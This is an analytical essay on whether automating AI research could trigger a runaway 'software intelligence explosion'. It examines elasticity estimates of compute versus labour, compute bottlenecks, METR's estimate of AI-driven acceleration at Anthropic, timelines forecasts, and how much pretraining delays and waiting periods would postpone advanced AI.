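With φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and a = 0.5, the first condition holds (1.2) but the second fails (0.85). The third condition is much stricter because research effort can't rise past a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers there are. If φ were above 1, even a constant number of human researchers would produce accelerating progress. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

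Evidence on φ + λ is less clear. Whitfill and Wu cite a 2024 survey of methods, which found that the sum could be above 1 but that results were mixed across fields. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more definite. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, they argue that the loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, and that the first AI systems to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months on the same chips. Much of the disagreement is therefore about σ.

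### Estimates from four companies' spending

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their money between compute and staff from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If a company minimises its costs, the formula for Y implies

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant,

where H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The slope of the line is therefore the elasticity. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour look like strong substitutes.

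But a useful experiment in 2024 needed more compute than one in 2014, because the models were larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which replaces K with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. The price of each experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies kept shifting their spending towards compute. The estimated elasticity falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra labour would add nothing without more experiments.

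If labour rose a thousandfold with compute fixed and a = 0.5, output would increase about 330-fold at an elasticity of 2.58, but not at all at an elasticity of zero.

We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments a company could run is therefore constant in their data, although it is one of the two inputs in the second version. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second version's regression, which helps explain its close fit (R² = 0.98).

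Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments used about nine times as much compute in 2024 as its final training runs, while Whitfill and Wu assumed that experiments used a third as much as training runs. The error wouldn't bias the slope if the ratio had stayed constant for ten years, but nobody has shown that it did.

The first version is also less certain than its standard error suggests. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity fell below 1, to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 changes the condition for explosive growth from φ + λ > 1 to φ > 1. The practical difference is less drastic, because at 0.89 a thousandfold increase in labour would still raise output about sixteenfold, and the ceiling on output would be more than 300 times the starting level.

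### Getting more out of the same chips

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the shortage of compute one of the strongest objections to a runaway acceleration in software. New ideas have to be tested on chips, and going from a thousand AI researchers to a million would not increase the number of chips they share. Several workarounds are possible, but each has limits.

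**Smaller experiments.** Researchers could test an idea on a model a thousandth of the size and extrapolate, so the compute for one large experiment would be enough for a thousand small ones. Whitfill and Wu include this in their second version and find that a fixed saving does not change the condition for explosive growth. The saving raises research effort once, but growth would keep accelerating only if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating.

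Small experiments can also be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and others that pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the scale of leading models but only 1.5 a year at small scale. Some of the most valuable ideas would therefore look unimpressive in a small test.

**Better choice of experiments.** A good researcher learns more from ten experiments than a poor one does from fifty. In TasteVal, the best model already needed less than half the GPU time of the best human expert. This reply is stronger than it may seem, because it changes the mathematics. Suppose better software also makes each GPU-hour of experiments more informative, in proportion to A^m, with m between 0 and 1. Even if compute and labour are complements, the ceiling on research effort now rises with A, and the condition becomes

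φ + mλ > 1.

If m = 1, the elasticity no longer matters. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, m would have to exceed about 0.71, which means each doubling of software efficiency would have to keep making a GPU-hour about 64% more informative.

The best possible choice of experiments sets a limit on how much researchers can gain by choosing better ones. Researchers might be near that limit or a factor of a thousand away. TasteVal shows quick recent gains on small, scored tasks, but these gains are little evidence about choosing experiments for a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

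Better software reduces the compute agents need for inference, so a company can run more agents or give the freed chips to experiments. Chips can be freed only once, so this gain is limited. If agents used a fifth of a company's research chips, taking over all of them would give experiments at most 25% more chips. Running more agents adds labour, which is no longer the scarce input.

More efficient training algorithms look more promising because they reduce the compute that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu reply that a company will also use these algorithms to train its largest models. Those models then become more capable, and a test that reproduces their behaviour needs as much compute as before.

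Eth and Davidson note that training time is a separate obstacle, since each new generation of AI could take months to train. If training takes three months, a company can train at most four successive generations a year. It could use a more efficient algorithm to train an equally good model faster, but it would give up some of the improvement it could have gained by training for the full three months. Eth and Davidson think there are plausible ways around both this obstacle and the shortage of chips.

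A further argument concerns the final training run. In an extreme example, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as

C = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more compute, so capability can't rise above T². The example exaggerates the problem to make it clear. Anthropic's statement that it advanced the frontier in 2026 with some training runs of at most 10²⁶ operations suggests that the limit, if there is one, was not yet binding.

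The number of chips isn't fixed either, because better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. This feedback loop is slower than one in software because companies have to build factories and data centres. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. However, a 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, which Cunningham and colleagues build on, shows that several weak loops can together produce acceleration even if none could alone.

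### Measuring the loop directly

Since σ is so hard to estimate, Cunningham and colleagues try to do without it. They ask how much research productivity rises when models become slightly more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Their condition for acceleration that continues without more staff or chips is

R × P × G > 1.

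R is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. P is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index. G is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.7.

They put R at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort seemed to triple each year. They put G at about 6.5, based on the historical relation between training compute and the index. P therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive.

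To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI had quadrupled productivity by the time of Opus 4.8, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain would be about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues consider even fourfold an overestimate, and that figure refers to people's work, which is only one input to research.

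On these figures, the loop was a little over half as strong as it needed to be. But the result depends heavily on the value for algorithmic progress, which comes from a 2024 study of pretraining alone. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed models and benchmarks on one scale, so that it could compare models that had never been run on the same tests. It estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's February 2026 estimate, which covers all stages of training, is tenfold a year.

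The table repeats the calculation with these figures, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research, R | Gain per index point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The estimated gain of 9% fails the first test, roughly meets the second and passes the third. This doesn't show that AI development has begun a self-sustaining acceleration, because research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort also grew sixfold a year, R would return to 1 and the threshold to 15%.

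The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, as it did between earlier generations of models. Even a loop that passed the test might speed up only work that is easy to check, such as optimising code, while broader abilities improved more slowly.

### Signs of acceleration at Anthropic

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) summarises how a small METR team estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Over 11 weeks, the team examined benchmark results for released and unreleased models, along with training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

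The team is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted evidence, which it says it did to avoid helping competitors. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

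The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, converts METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) stress that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In the formula for Y, with compute fixed and a = 0.5, raising research output 1.7-fold takes 2.6 times the labour at an elasticity of 2, and 5.7 times at 0.5. If part of Anthropic's progress comes from buying more chips, AI must have sped up the rest more than 1.7-fold.

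Under the same formula, four times the labour would raise output 1.6 times if σ is 0.5 and 2.25 times if σ is 2. METR's range includes both figures, so the present speed-up is weak evidence about σ. It is compatible with a runaway loop and with one that stops once output has doubled. The two cases would diverge widely only after much more automation.

### Forecasts

Forecasters have changed their minds quickly. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave a median of 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

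In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They defined this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They based the forecast mainly on METR's report and supported it with several calculations.

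| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gain per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

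The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods extend a short, steep trend and several rely on data about the same company. The simplest methods leave out both the speedup from automation, which could make their dates too late, and any compute bottleneck, which could make them too early.

The forecasters' own record is also a reason for caution. In August, the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had just changed the model to rely more on how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtracted one from the speed-up, so that a programmer who works 1.5 times as fast counts as 0.5, estimated how quickly the result doubles, and extended the trend. Either the model was badly wrong about the pace of progress or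 METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues mostly conclude that the model was wrong, but they hadn't worked out why when they published the new dates.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets an even earlier date from METR's finding. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The result depends mostly on that condition. As the first formula shows, a company can double its speed by automating half its work and then get no faster, so one doubling isn't evidence that another will follow.

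### How much a training delay would postpone

Researchers also use these models to estimate what slowing down would achieve. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

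The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research and development continues. Researchers can keep improving algorithms with the models they have, and the January run will benefit from what they find, but they go six weeks without the new model's help. Losing 2 to 3 days out of 42 is equivalent to research going about 5% to 7% slower during the delay. The delay would matter more if the new model would have sped up research by much more than that, or if the company needed the large training run to learn what to do next.

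In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay can erase much of Anthropic's lead over a competitor and still hardly change when somebody develops a dangerous model.

A waiting period affects the feedback loop more directly, because a company can't use each new model for AI research until some time after training. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, and Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days for the industry.

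| Policy | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's median estimates, with wide uncertainty. Lifland assumes that the wait applies throughout the acceleration and, for the longer wait, makes the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The delays grow because each generation arrives later and so starts helping with the next one later.

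Gould and Bostock (2026) get similar results in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so this is not independent confirmation. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

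The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and low estimates for milder measures support its case. The 2-to-3-day estimate also covers only the pretraining delay. In a reply to StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work, which would slow its capabilities research as well.
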